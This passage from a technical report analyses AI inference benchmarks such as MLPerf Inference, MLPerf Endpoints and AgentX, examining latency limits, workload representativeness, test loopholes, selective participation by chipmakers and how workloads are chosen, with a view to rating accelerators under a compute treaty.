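Submitters may enter chips that nobody can buy yet. Each result has one of three labels: "available" for systems on sale or for rent, "preview" for those that must be available by the next round, and a third label for research and internal hardware.

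### The language tests from Llama 2 70B to GPT-OSS 120B

| Test | Model released | First results | Weights (used per token) | Timed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | v4.0, March 2024 | 70 billion (all) | chat questions, at most 4,096 tokens with the answer |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | v4.1, August 2024 | 47 billion (13 billion) | general questions, mathematics, code |
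| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | v5.0, April 2025 | 405 billion (all) | long documents: 9,400 tokens in, 680 out on average |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | v5.1, September 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | hard problems that call for long reasoning |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | v6.0, April 2026 | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | medical summaries: 5,000 tokens in, 1,250 out on average |

All five tests appeared eight or nine months after the models they use. MLPerf Training moved more slowly, adding its first MoE language model almost two years after MLPerf Inference did.

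Mixtral 8x7B was that first MoE test. In insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024), Miro Hodak, who co-chairs the group behind the suite, said the group added it because many key players in AI were embracing the design. The test's mixture of questions, mathematics and code was sensible because different kinds of text can use different experts.

Mixtral, though, places few MoE-specific demands on hardware. Its weights take up 47 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so the whole model fits on one H100 and no token has to travel to an expert on another chip. Each token uses two of eight experts. If tokens are spread evenly across the experts, a batch of 16 requests uses about 99% of them at each step, so the chip reads nearly all the weights, as it would for a dense model. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes and need at least nine H100s, even without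 any user's cache, so traffic between chips became a significant part of an MoE inference test only in September 2025.

MLCommons added Llama 3.1 405B because it wanted to cover the longer inputs and outputs of document search, agents and reasoning. It used four collections of long texts, with tasks such as summarizing government reports and finding single facts in long, cluttered documents. The prompts average 9,400 tokens, far more than Llama 2 70B can accept but only about 7% of the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 can handle. But the answers are only a fourteenth as long as the prompts, so the benchmark mainly tests prefill and is of little use for judging how well accelerators run reasoning models.

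The DeepSeek-R1 test filled that gap. It draws on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, and each run includes at least 4,388 requests. MLCommons uses the same problems to check accuracy and measure speed, so the chips must generate the model's full chains of reasoning during the timed run.

### The latency limit as part of the workload

MLCommons first set its limits to suit a person reading a chatbot's answer. The limit of 100 milliseconds per token for the small Llama 3.1 8B test corresponds to about 480 words a minute, which MLCommons notes is well above normal reading speed. The limits have since become much tighter. The last column of the table converts each TPOT limit into the slowest permitted speed for one user.

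| Test and scenario | TTFT limit | TPOT limit | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, server | 2 s | 200 ms | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 0.45 s | 40 ms | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 6 s | 175 ms | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, server | 2 s | 100 ms | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
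| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2 s | 15 ms | 67 |

To set the interactive limits for Llama 2 70B, MLCommons reviewed industry research, user surveys and performance data from services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity in late 2024. It concluded that users need a typical speed of 20 to 50 tokens per second. It then required 25 tokens per second for nearly every request so that the service would stay responsive at busy times.

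Version 6.0 introduced a limit of 15 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-R1. By MLCommons' conversion, this is about 3,200 words a minute, so the limit is not based on reading speed. A user of a reasoning model has to wait until the reasoning ends, and a chain of 10,000 tokens takes over 13 minutes at 80 milliseconds per token and two and a half minutes at 15. MLCommons justifies the new scenario by citing growing demand for fast responses in mathematics, complex coding and similar work.

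The two DeepSeek-R1 scenarios use the same model and problems but load the chips very differently. Multiplying throughput by the time per token gives the number of requests in decode at once, which can be estimated from Nvidia's best results in version 6.0. In the server scenario, Nvidia reports 1,555,110 tokens per second on 288 GB300 chips in four racks of 72. At 80 milliseconds per token, that is at most about 124,000 simultaneous requests, or 31,000 per rack. In the interactive scenario, it reports 250,634 tokens per second, or at most about 3,800 simultaneous requests. Nvidia doesn't state how many chips produced the interactive result, but one rack is a reasonable guess.

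DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer. If each rack holds one copy of the model, an expert gets up to about 970 tokens per step in the server scenario and up to about 120 in the interactive one. At 970 tokens, the H100 and the H20 are both past their ridge points (295 and 37), so the H100 has its full lead of 6.7 times. At 120, memory bandwidth limits the H100, and its lead shrinks to about 2.7 times. This is only an illustration, because it applies batch sizes from Nvidia's newer chips to older ones and ignores the cache and the links. Still, it suggests that changing one number in the rules can more than halve the performance ratio between two chips.

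A tight limit also makes memory capacity less useful. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, which is 72 gigabytes in 15 milliseconds, or about half of its capacity. In 80 milliseconds it could read all of its memory more than twice. If an operator fills the memory with weights and caches that every step must read, the chip will miss the 15-millisecond limit. Speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens and then checks them together, allows more time per step. If two of three drafted tokens are correct on average, each step yields three tokens and may take 45 milliseconds. MLCommons first allowed the technique in this scenario.

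Fast links between chips help too, because they let an operator spread the experts over more chips so that each has fewer weights to read. NVIDIA did this for its interactive entry. The tight limit therefore favours large groups of closely linked chips over separate eight-chip servers. In principle it also favours chips with small, extremely fast memory, such as Groq's and Cerebras's.

Even the looser server limit changes the ratios. NVIDIA published these speeds per chip for DeepSeek-R1 in version 5.1, although MLCommons did not verify the H200 figures:

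| Chip (number in the system) | Offline, tokens per second | Server, tokens per second | Server as a share of offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (8) | 1,253 | 556 | 44% |
| GB200 (72) | 4,024 | 2,327 | 58% |
| GB300 (72) | 5,842 | 2,907 | 50% |

The GB200 is 3.2 times as fast as the H200 offline and 4.2 times as fast with the server limits. The GB300 is 1.45 times as fast as the GB200 offline, but only 1.25 times as fast with the server limits.

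Part of this penalty came from immature software. In version 6.0, six months later, the same GB300 hardware reached 8,064 tokens per second in the server scenario and 9,821 offline, raising server throughput from 50% to 82% of offline throughput. A regulator who had fixed the GB300's rating when the test was new would have understated its server throughput by a factor of almost three and its offline throughput by a factor of 1.7. Results under a latency limit may be closer to real use, but in this case they also changed more as the software improved.

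### GPT-OSS 120B: accuracy on hard problems, speed on easy ones

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B is a reasoning model whose effort setting (low, medium or high) influences how much it reasons before answering. Each earlier MLPerf Inference test used one dataset both to check accuracy and to measure speed. For GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons used separate datasets.

The accuracy half uses high effort and allows up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The model must solve 82.92% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 74.95% of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.68% of the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench v6. Because a reasoning model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the system attempts each problem several times: eight for AIME, five for GPQA and three for LiveCodeBench. (In one passage MLCommons writes AIME25 instead of AIME 2024. The targets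 and NVIDIA's list both have 2024, so the other is probably a slip.)

The speed half of the benchmark runs the model at low reasoning effort. The model summarizes medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Prompts average 5,000 tokens and outputs average 1,250, with a maximum of 10,240.

MLCommons gives two main reasons for the split. First, operators run such models on work ranging from quick routine requests to problems with many steps, and the two halves are meant to reflect both ends of that range. Second, separate datasets let the task force choose the best data for each purpose and change a test more easily in later rounds.

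The split creates an obvious loophole, since a submitter could run the model carefully for the accuracy check and carelessly for the timing. MLCommons added two compliance tests to close it:

- TEST07 runs GPQA-Diamond in the mode used for timing and checks the answers. MLCommons left out the other two accuracy datasets because running all three would take too much computing.
- TEST09 checks that the average summary is within 10% of the length that the reference code produces.

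Output length has both a lower and an upper limit because a system could gain from either shorter or longer outputs. Shorter outputs keep the caches small, while longer ones spread the work of processing a 5,000-token article over more output tokens, which raises the measured tokens per second. But neither compliance test checks the quality of the summaries. GPQA questions are much shorter than medical articles, so a shortcut that mainly harms the processing of long prompts might pass both tests.

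A larger problem is that the timed half uses a model that can reason but represents summarization far more than reasoning. To show how much this could matter, the next table applies the roofline formula to the timed requests and to a long piece of reasoning on the same model. The times are theoretical chip-seconds per request. They assume 16-bit weights and that 16 tokens share each weight fetch during decode, and they ignore the cache and the links.

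| Work | Prompt / answer (tokens) | H100 | H20 | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The timed summaries | 5,000 / 1,250 | 0.29 s | 0.54 s | H100, by 1.9 times |
| A long chain of reasoning | 1,000 / 10,000 | 1.91 s | 1.66 s | H20, by 1.15 times |

Under these assumptions, the chip that ranks higher on the test ranks lower on the work the test's name suggests. Larger batches would help the H100 in both rows, while cache reads would help the H20 in the lower row.

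The GPT-OSS 120B test is easier to defend as part of a suite than on its own. Many people do use reasoning models for routine tasks, and Red Hat, which submitted results, calls the workload demanding and its inputs highly variable. The suite also includes DeepSeek-R1, which times the long reasoning that GPT-OSS 120B leaves out. However, this defence depends on makers entering both tests, and AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 in version 6.0. Readers may also miss the difference between the tests. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists GPT-OSS 120B under reasoning models and names only the three accuracy datasets, so readers would naturally assume that the speeds come from competition mathematics.

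The summaries don't resemble the work of agents either, which carry out a task over many rounds of model output and tool results. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), such work, with long contexts and many turns, now dominates production inference traffic. The paper's benchmark goes up to a million tokens of context, 200 times the average GPT-OSS prompt.

### Retrieval and agents in version 6.1

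Version 6.1, of September 2026, went some way towards such systems. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes its two new tests.

The first test measures the speed of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in a collection of documents and a language model answers from them. One model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search program finds passages with similar vectors in a database, another model ranks them by relevance, and one or more language models write the answer. The reference version uses five models. The other tests time a single model, so this one is closer to what many organizations run. But it is a worse measure of the accelerator alone, because a faster search or a better host processor can also improve the result.

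The second new test runs a coding agent on an edge machine (a small local computer outside a data centre) and tests accuracy and speed separately. Daws (2026), in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1*, reports that it uses trajectories with many turns. Each turn adds text to the context, so the load changes during the task in a way that single questions don't capture. MLCommons added this test only for edge machines, so the suite still had no agent test for the large accelerators that a compute treaty would count, although MLCommons was preparing MLPerf Endpoints, a separate benchmark for deployed services. Version 6.1 also extended speculative decoding to a second interactive test.

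### Which makers skipped which tests

MLCommons lets submitters choose their tests, and the newest tests include the fewest chip makers. When the DeepSeek-R1 test began in version 5.1, only Nvidia's platform had results for it. In version 6.0, Nvidia's platform was the only one in the new interactive scenario and the only one with results on all the new models and scenarios. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, calls participation in the interactive scenario "robust". Participation could be robust with only Nvidia's platform present if several companies entered servers with Nvidia chips, but such entries don't help compare Nvidia with its rivals.

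The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) lists the main gaps in version 6.0. AMD submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. Its video generation result was in the open division, where submitters may change the model. Intel entered workstation chips and ordinary processors, which don't compete with the large accelerators. Cerebras was absent, so the results don't show whether its design benefits from the 15-millisecond limit.

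Makers overlap most on the oldest language test. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, was still the most popular test in version 6.0, with up to 24 submissions by Kanter's count. The Decoder gives AMD's own comparison of its MI355X with two Nvidia chips in servers with eight chips each:

| Test and scenario | MI355X relative to Nvidia's B200 | MI355X relative to Nvidia's B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | about 100% | 92% |
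| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 115% | 82% |

These results seem reproducible, since nine partners entered systems with AMD chips and their scores were within 4% of AMD's. The choice of test and scenario affects the results far more, with the MI355X ranging from 82% to 104% of a B300. The geometric mean of the five B300 figures is 92%, but it would be 96% without GPT-OSS 120B. If a rating averaged whatever tests a maker entered, the maker could raise it by skipping its weakest ones. No row of the table measures long reasoning, and nobody could compare the two makers on it.

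A missing result doesn't necessarily mean that a chip is slow. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim reports that an AMD representative told the newsletter Key Context that the company intended to enter DeepSeek-R1 later. AMD did so in the next round. *Posts by Neha Mathews* lists five tests that AMD and its partners entered in version 6.1: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 2 70B, video generation and recommendations. The list still doesn't include Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.1 405B or the new retrieval test.

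HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline and server scenarios. Nvidia's large entries had 288 chips, so AMD's cluster could win even if each of its chips were only a little over 56% as fast as Nvidia's. First place therefore doesn't show which chip is faster. MLCommons publishes totals for whole systems and does not treat speed per chip as a primary result.

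Headline totals can mislead within a single maker's results as well. On GPT-OSS 120B in version 6.0, NVIDIA reports about 5% more tokens per second in the server scenario than offline, although offline entries have no latency limit. The two figures may come from different systems, or the offline run may have lost time at the end while a few long answers finished. For Vera Rubin in version 6.1, NVIDIA advertises up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300, while HardverFokusz.hu puts the advantage at 95%. Neither figure can serve as a general rating without the test and scenario that produced it.

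Some important chips have no results to convert into H100-equivalents. Google last entered one of its own chips, the TPU Trillium, in version 5.0, taekim reports. Google is among the 24 submitters of version 6.0, but with Nvidia hardware rather than its newer Ironwood TPU. Kanter's list for that round includes the Chinese company Lenovo, which used Nvidia chips, but no Chinese maker of AI accelerators. The round therefore has no result from Huawei that could be used to convert its Ascend chips.

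## Tests built from recorded use and updated continuously

AI software and workloads change too quickly for MLPerf Inference's six-month rounds to keep up. The GB300's server throughput on DeepSeek-R1 nearly tripled between two rounds, and coding agents now send requests far longer than any in the suite. Some benchmark designers publish results at any time to reflect software changes, and build tests from recordings of agents to match current workloads. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark from MLCommons, and AgentX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, do both.

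### MLPerf Endpoints: a test that needs only an address

MLCommons released a demonstration version on 19 March 2026 with entries from AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and NVIDIA, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*. Version 1.0 followed in November.

In MLPerf Inference, the load generator and the model server run together as one local program. Endpoints separates them by having its test program send requests to an API, the standard interface through which other software reaches a model. The test program needs only a web address, so MLCommons can test a rented cloud service the same way as a server the submitter owns.

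Someone rating chips cannot tell from a service's web address which chips it runs on. MLCommons requires a description of the hardware and software with each entry, but a regulator would still have to check that description on site. The service may also perform worse than the model it claims to run. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 public services that run open models with copies of those models that Artificial Analysis hosts itself. It found 24 services significantly less accurate, far more than chance would produce. Providers store weights in fewer bits or cap the length of answers to save money, and some have bugs. A speed test through an API therefore needs an accuracy check.

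Submitters can enter results whenever they are ready and add to them later as their software improves. Other members still review each entry. David Kanter, who heads MLPerf, argues in Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026) that two rounds a year suited the pace of new hardware, but that software now changes faster. With rolling results, buyers could see gains from software updates within weeks.

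### A curve of measured points

Endpoints also replaces the single score with a curve. In each run, the test program keeps a fixed number of requests active (the concurrency) and measures total throughput and the speed each user gets. The submitter repeats this at 7 to 32 levels of concurrency and must cover four ranges, from light load with fast responses to heavy load with high throughput. Between levels, the submitter may change the batch size and how the model is split across chips.

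With a curve, the reader chooses the latency limit. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports a verified DeepSeek-R1 result of 441,740 tokens per second with 16,384 simultaneous requests, from an intermediate version in July 2026. One request in twenty took 5.77 seconds or more to return its first token. MLPerf Inference would reject that run because its server scenario allows DeepSeek-R1 two seconds. In Endpoints, the run is a valid point on the curve and is useful to anyone who can tolerate the wait.

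MLCommons counts only measured points. Suppose a system delivers 10,000 tokens per second in total when each user gets 40 per second, and 4,000 when each user gets 80. A straight line between the two points would give 7,000 at 60 per user, but the system may never reach that, because performance can drop suddenly, for instance when the users' caches no longer fit in memory. MLCommons therefore draws steps instead of lines and credits the system with 4,000, the highest total measured at 60 or more per user. Kanter says that interpolating between points could misstate performance by 20% to 30%.

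The steps protect buyers from exaggerated claims, but the resulting ratings can understate what a system can do. An owner who wanted a low rating under a treaty could choose the measurement points that show the least of the system's capability.

### The agent tasks in version 1.0

The agent tests in version 1.0 use three open models: Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The requests in these tests come from "trajectories", records of every step an agent takes on a task. Some trajectories come from coding tasks, in which the agent reads files, runs commands and adds each result to its context. The others come from business processes, such as handling a customer's case.

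Workato, which automates business processes, built the business part. Xu (2026) explains in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* that this part strains hardware differently from coding. Each case starts with a very large prompt of tool definitions, rules and policies, and often ends after a few turns. Thousands of cases share that opening text, so a system gains most by processing it once and reusing the cache. Coding sessions run longer and build up large caches of their own.

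In July 2026, Xu counted more than 900 trajectories and 30,000 turns. The larger of the two reference models was then Kimi K2.6, but Kimi K3 had replaced it by November. In MLPerf Inference, the first results for a model came eight or nine months after the model's release.

NVIDIA (2026) plots how context length grows in the 230 trajectories with more than ten model responses. The median is about 30,000 tokens at the first response and about 200,000 by the 300th. Few trajectories have that many responses, so the later figure describes only the longest sessions. The median at the first response is already six times the average prompt length in the GPT-OSS 120B test.

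The benchmark has two checks that fast systems still do the tasks correctly. During the timed runs, it compares the model's tool calls and its reading of the business task with reference values. Separately, the model has to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. This second check may not cover every configuration, because submitters can tune each point on the curve differently, but MLCommons' checking program expects one accuracy result for the whole curve. According to Tech Field Day, Kanter also acknowledged that judging the quality of agents' work is a hard problem that MLPerf is still working on.

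### Vera Rubin and the GB300 on Kimi K3

One result in version 1.0 compares Nvidia's Vera Rubin with its predecessor on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. For each system, Nvidia picked the best measured point that gave each user at least 50 tokens per second. The last two rows of the table are derived from the others.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | provisional, review pending | verified |
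| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |

NVIDIA advertises the ratio per kilowatt, which is about 11. The ratio per chip is 28, because each Vera Rubin chip has two and a half times the power budget of the older chip. In MLPerf Training, the same two generations differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

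Much of the ratio of 28 probably comes from a weak GB300 entry, which served one request per chip. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source program for serving models, ran Kimi K3 on AgentX with 16 GB300s and served 48 agents at about 63 tokens per second each. The Endpoints entry used three times as many chips for the same number of agents. The tests differ, since AgentX leaves the wait for the first token out of its speed figure and counts agents that are waiting for a tool. But if 16 chips could also have carried the Endpoints load, the ratio per chip would fall to about 9. The stepped curve adds a smaller distortion because the GB300's point lies well above the required speed, and the curve doesn't reflect what the chip could do at exactly 50.

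The required speed per user also affects the ratio. Every system can serve very few users near its maximum speed. The newer chip's advantage therefore becomes very large as the required speed approaches the older chip's maximum, and infinite above it, where the older chip can serve no one. On AgentX, NVIDIA measured Vera Rubin at up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user, using a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that figure. If a regulator used either number to convert Vera Rubins into H100-equivalents, the resulting rating would mostly reflect the choice of required speed and the effort put into the older chip's entry.

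### AgentX: coding sessions without their content

AgentX is part of InferenceX, an open-source suite that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. Its earlier tests used requests of fixed length, typically 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, whose dataset cost more than $3 million according to Quilici and colleagues. The fixed-length tests remain available, but NVIDIA reports that SemiAnalysis has put them in "maintenance mode".

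The raw material is sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from users who agreed to take part. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes how a session becomes a test:

1. A program between the user and the model records when each request starts and ends, how many tokens go in and out, and which conversation or subagent it belongs to. (A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task.)
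2. SemiAnalysis deletes the prompts, code and tool results. In their place it keeps a code for each block of 64 tokens. The code also depends on all earlier blocks in the session, so two requests have the same codes exactly as far as their text is identical.
3. The test program fills the blocks with made-up coding text, always the same for the same code. It then rebuilds the order of events, including subagents that work in parallel and pauses while tools run.
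4. Each system replays the sessions for an hour at each level of concurrency, after a warm-up that fills its caches. A simulated agent sends its next request only after the earlier ones it depends on have finished.

The first version contains 393 sessions. The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output, and 44% of sessions use subagents. According to vLLM, a system can reuse more than 96% of the input from its cache, because each request repeats the conversation so far and adds a little at the end.

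Tests need to preserve that overlap to rate chips accurately. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B handling one median request at a time, a roofline estimate that includes attention and cache reads makes the H100 about 4.5 times as fast as the H20 if each chip has to process the whole prompt. If each can reuse 96% of the prompt, most of the arithmetic is unnecessary and the H100 is only about 1.4 times as fast. A test with the right lengths but no reuse would overstate this ratio by a factor of about three.

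Made-up text can distort the gain from speculative decoding, which depends on how predictable the text is. SemiAnalysis therefore measures how many drafted tokens each model accepts on real coding text, and imposes that number during the test. In MLPerf Training, unfamiliar text had also unbalanced the routers of mixture-of-experts models, and SemiAnalysis lists no similar correction for this. Artificial coding text may be close enough to real coding text to avoid the imbalance, but nobody can check this from the recordings alone, because the original text is gone.

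AgentX also can't measure the quality of an agent's work. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends a separate test for that, whereas Endpoints checks both speed and quality in one benchmark.

### What happened when developers tuned to it

SemiAnalysis counts more than 50 changes that developers made to public serving software using AgentX as a guide, and Quilici and colleagues count more than 70. They call these changes the benchmark's most valuable product so far. Developers therefore did tune to the test, but it is unclear whether other users benefit.

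vLLM's largest reported gain came from a single setting. Normally, one agent's long new prompt can occupy a chip for many steps while short requests wait behind it. vLLM capped the share of a long prompt at 512 tokens per step, which left room for the others. On Nvidia's B300, this raised total throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro by up to 93% and made responses about 2.3 times as fast. Anyone who serves a mixture of long and short requests could gain from the change. The cost falls on the long request, which waits longer for its first token, and vLLM advises operators who care about that wait to choose a higher cap.

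Other lessons depend more on what SemiAnalysis recorded. In vLLM's tests, sending each new request to the least busy chip worked worse than always returning an agent to the same one. Pauses between turns are short in these sessions, so the agent's cache is usually still there. The result could reverse with users who take long breaks. Some changes suit only one model. Splitting the cache by position in the text helped with Kimi K3, but on DeepSeek V4 it only matched the existing method, even after a lot of work.

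Quilici and colleagues say that most of the improvements carry over to production traffic. This is plausible because systems score better on the test when they handle long, repetitive sessions well, and real agents produce such sessions. However, Quilici and colleagues and vLLM all have a stake in the claim. SemiAnalysis mostly tests the public versions of the software with published settings, so there is little to gain from a special build made for the benchmark.

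Artificial Analysis takes a different precaution in its rival test, AA-AgentPerf. The company gives chipmakers 500 sample trajectories for tuning and keeps the full set private, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. This makes it harder to tune to particular sessions, but outsiders can't rerun the test, and rival states might not accept ratings from a dataset that only one company can see.

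### Measuring how representative a test is

A recorded test is not automatically representative. For any pair of chips, the test's error is

error = (speed ratio on the test) / (speed ratio in real use) − 1

If one chip is twice as fast as another on the test but only 1.6 times as fast in use, the error is 25%. Measuring this error requires running the same real work on both chips.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2023) came close to such a measurement at Meta with *Mystique*, a tool that records a working AI model in PyTorch, the software framework Meta uses to build its models. The recording lists every operation in order, with the size and number format of its inputs, and the tool replays those operations as a benchmark. Making a recording takes a few lines of code and barely slows the original program. The replays closely matched the originals in running time and in measures of hardware activity.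 Liang and colleagues also ran the generated benchmarks on other hardware.

Mystique is automated because a large cloud company may run thousands of models, while the version of MLPerf Training examined in the paper had seven. It picks the most common traces from the company's live systems, so the choice follows actual use instead of a committee's judgement. The traces still reflect some decisions that engineers made for their existing chips. Meta's engineers had customized few operations, but those took up a lot of GPU time. A chip with a very different design might do the same job better with other operations, but replaying the traces would not measure that advantage.

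Tang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *AIBench Training*, measured coverage instead. They surveyed internet services with 17 companies, chose 19 tasks for their own Chinese-led suite, and compared it with MLPerf Training:

| Property | AIBench Training 1.1 | MLPerf Training 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 19 | 6 |
| Most time-consuming functions on the chip | 30 | 9 |
| Computation (million operations) | 0.09 to 282,830 | 0.21 to 29,000 |
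| Weights (millions) | 0.03 to 110 | 5.2 to 110 |
| Memory utilization | 0.08 to 0.61 | 0.08 to 0.61 |

The larger suite covers more kinds of computation, which makes it harder for a chipmaker to do well by optimizing a few functions. But both suites span the same range of memory utilization, so the additional tasks may add little variety in one of the properties that most affect chip ratings. A suite can also include everything people do and still misrepresent their work by giving rare tasks the same weight as common ones.

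Wide coverage did not keep the suite current. Its largest model in 2021 had 110 million weights, although OpenAI had described GPT-3, which is about 1,600 times as large, a year earlier. Tang and colleagues themselves warned that models go out of date quickly, while a benchmark often takes more than a year to design, build and get adopted.

### Whose work gets recorded

The AgentX data comes from users of one company's coding agent who agreed to share their sessions. SemiAnalysis also excludes sessions with fewer than 20 requests, which skews the data towards long tasks. Other recordings of agents look quite different. The last column of the table gives the estimated cache size for one request, assuming the 70 kilobytes per token that Liu uses for DeepSeek-V3.2.

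| Recorded by | Work | Typical input (tokens) | Cache per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | volunteers' Claude Code sessions | 142,000 (median) | 9.9 GB |
| Artificial Analysis | open models fixing problems in public code | 27,000 (mean) | 1.9 GB |
| Applied Compute | training runs for various deployed agents | about 10,000 | 0.7 GB |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a median, another is a mean, and Applied Compute describes only where its prompts cluster. Still, the typical values differ by a factor of fourteen, which is enough to change which chip ranks first. Memory capacity matters more in long sessions, while arithmetic speed and bandwidth matter more in short ones.

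One answer is to record more groups. The method works for any agent whose requests pass through a recording program, so a state that considered Claude Code unrepresentative could contribute sessions from its own developers. The parties would then have to decide how much weight to give each group, and a state could submit sessions that overstated or concealed its chips' performance. Artificial Analysis avoids recruiting users by having three open models work on public code. Anyone could repeat this procedure, but the tasks come from a benchmark designer rather than from users.

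### Privacy

The three projects remove the text in different ways to protect users' code and prompts. SemiAnalysis keeps only the shape of each session. Workato publishes real business workflows but simulates the customers. Mystique records the sizes of the matrices that a model multiplies, and Liang and colleagues planned to disguise the operations as well.

For a compute treaty, the data that is harder to obtain belongs to AI companies and governments. A trace of operations can reveal much about a model's design, and request patterns show how heavily a service is used and for what kind of work. Companies already share such information with chipmakers to get better chips, but they would have less reason to share it with a foreign inspector, and a military operator would have even less. A treaty test would therefore probably draw on commercial and volunteer data, even if some of the computing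 it was meant to measure involved different kinds of work.

### Comparing results over time

Rolling publication and changing workloads affect comparability differently. If the workload stays fixed, as in AgentX 1.0, which fixes its sessions and random seed, a chip's score changes only because its software improved. But rolling publication lets makers choose when to publish, so a maker can compare a freshly tuned new chip with an old result for its predecessor or a rival. In a fixed round, everyone has the same deadline.

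Publishing results quickly also leaves less time to check them. NVIDIA published its Vera Rubin result on Kimi K3 before the review was complete, and Koparkar opens the company's announcement with the tenfold gain and calls it provisional only further down. Automatic publication can let obvious errors through. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* gives the fastest time per output token as 0.0 milliseconds, which no chip can achieve. A buyer can ignore such a number, but if a treaty took ratings straight from a live results page, someone would need to catch the error before the rating was used.

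When the workload changes, the usual way to convert old scores to the new scale is to run both versions on the same systems, which is called linking. Artificial Analysis did this when it revised its accuracy index in November 2026. It corrected the answers to two questions, changed the grading model and repeated each question more often, then scored 45 services under both versions. The overall index moved by an average of 1.6 points, well within its margin of error of more than 4 points.

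Linking works less well when the new test measures a different kind of work. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 delivers up to 40 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on the old fixed-length test with DeepSeek-R1. On AgentX the figure is up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. Part of the difference is probably due to memory, because Kimi K3's weights would take 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes. A factor that converted the H200's old score to the new scale would be wrong for the GB300, so the parties would have to include every type of chip they own when linking the tests.

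## Who chooses the workloads: MLCommons and China's own suites

Even a test built from recorded sessions depends on who chooses the sessions. MLCommons members choose the workloads for MLPerf, and most of the members that submit results make, sell or rent the chips being tested. MLCommons uses separate procedures to choose workloads and judge results. Huawei's chips no longer appear in the results, and Chinese institutions have written several benchmark suites of their own.

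### How a workload gets into MLPerf

MLCommons has separate working groups for training and inference, and each group decides which tests it wants in a round. MLPerf's submission rules, in their version of May 2024, prescribe these steps:

1. The working group decides how many tests it can handle in the round, which the rules call its carrying capacity.
2. Members propose domains to add or drop. (A domain is an area of use, such as image generation.) The group looks for a consensus in one or two meetings and votes if it can't find one. It may add at most two tests per round and aims for one or none.
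3. The working groups compare their choices, and one person takes charge of each new domain for all of them.
4. A task force turns the domain into a concrete proposal, ideally within two months. Meanwhile, MLCommons forms an advisory board for the domain.
5. The advisory board approves the proposal, rejects it or asks for changes, and the task force revises it until the board agrees.
6. The working group accepts or rejects the approved proposal, again by consensus or by vote.

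The rules also contain a model timetable, counted back from the day of submission:

| Weeks before submission | Stage |
|---|---|
| 28 | Decision on carrying capacity |
| 26 | Choice of domains |
| 24 | Task forces start on proposals, advisory board forms |
| 20 | Advisory board approves, model frozen |
| 16 | Reference code complete, only bug fixes from here on |
| 12 | Reference training runs due (training tests only) |
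| 4 | Reference code final |
| 0 | Submission |

The advisory board is the main outside check. Working groups promise to "try their hardest" to get opinions from people who don't submit results. The board can block a proposal, but the working group chooses the domain beforehand and makes the final decision afterwards. The rules don't specify who appoints the board or how large it is, and they let some working groups replace it with their own consensus.

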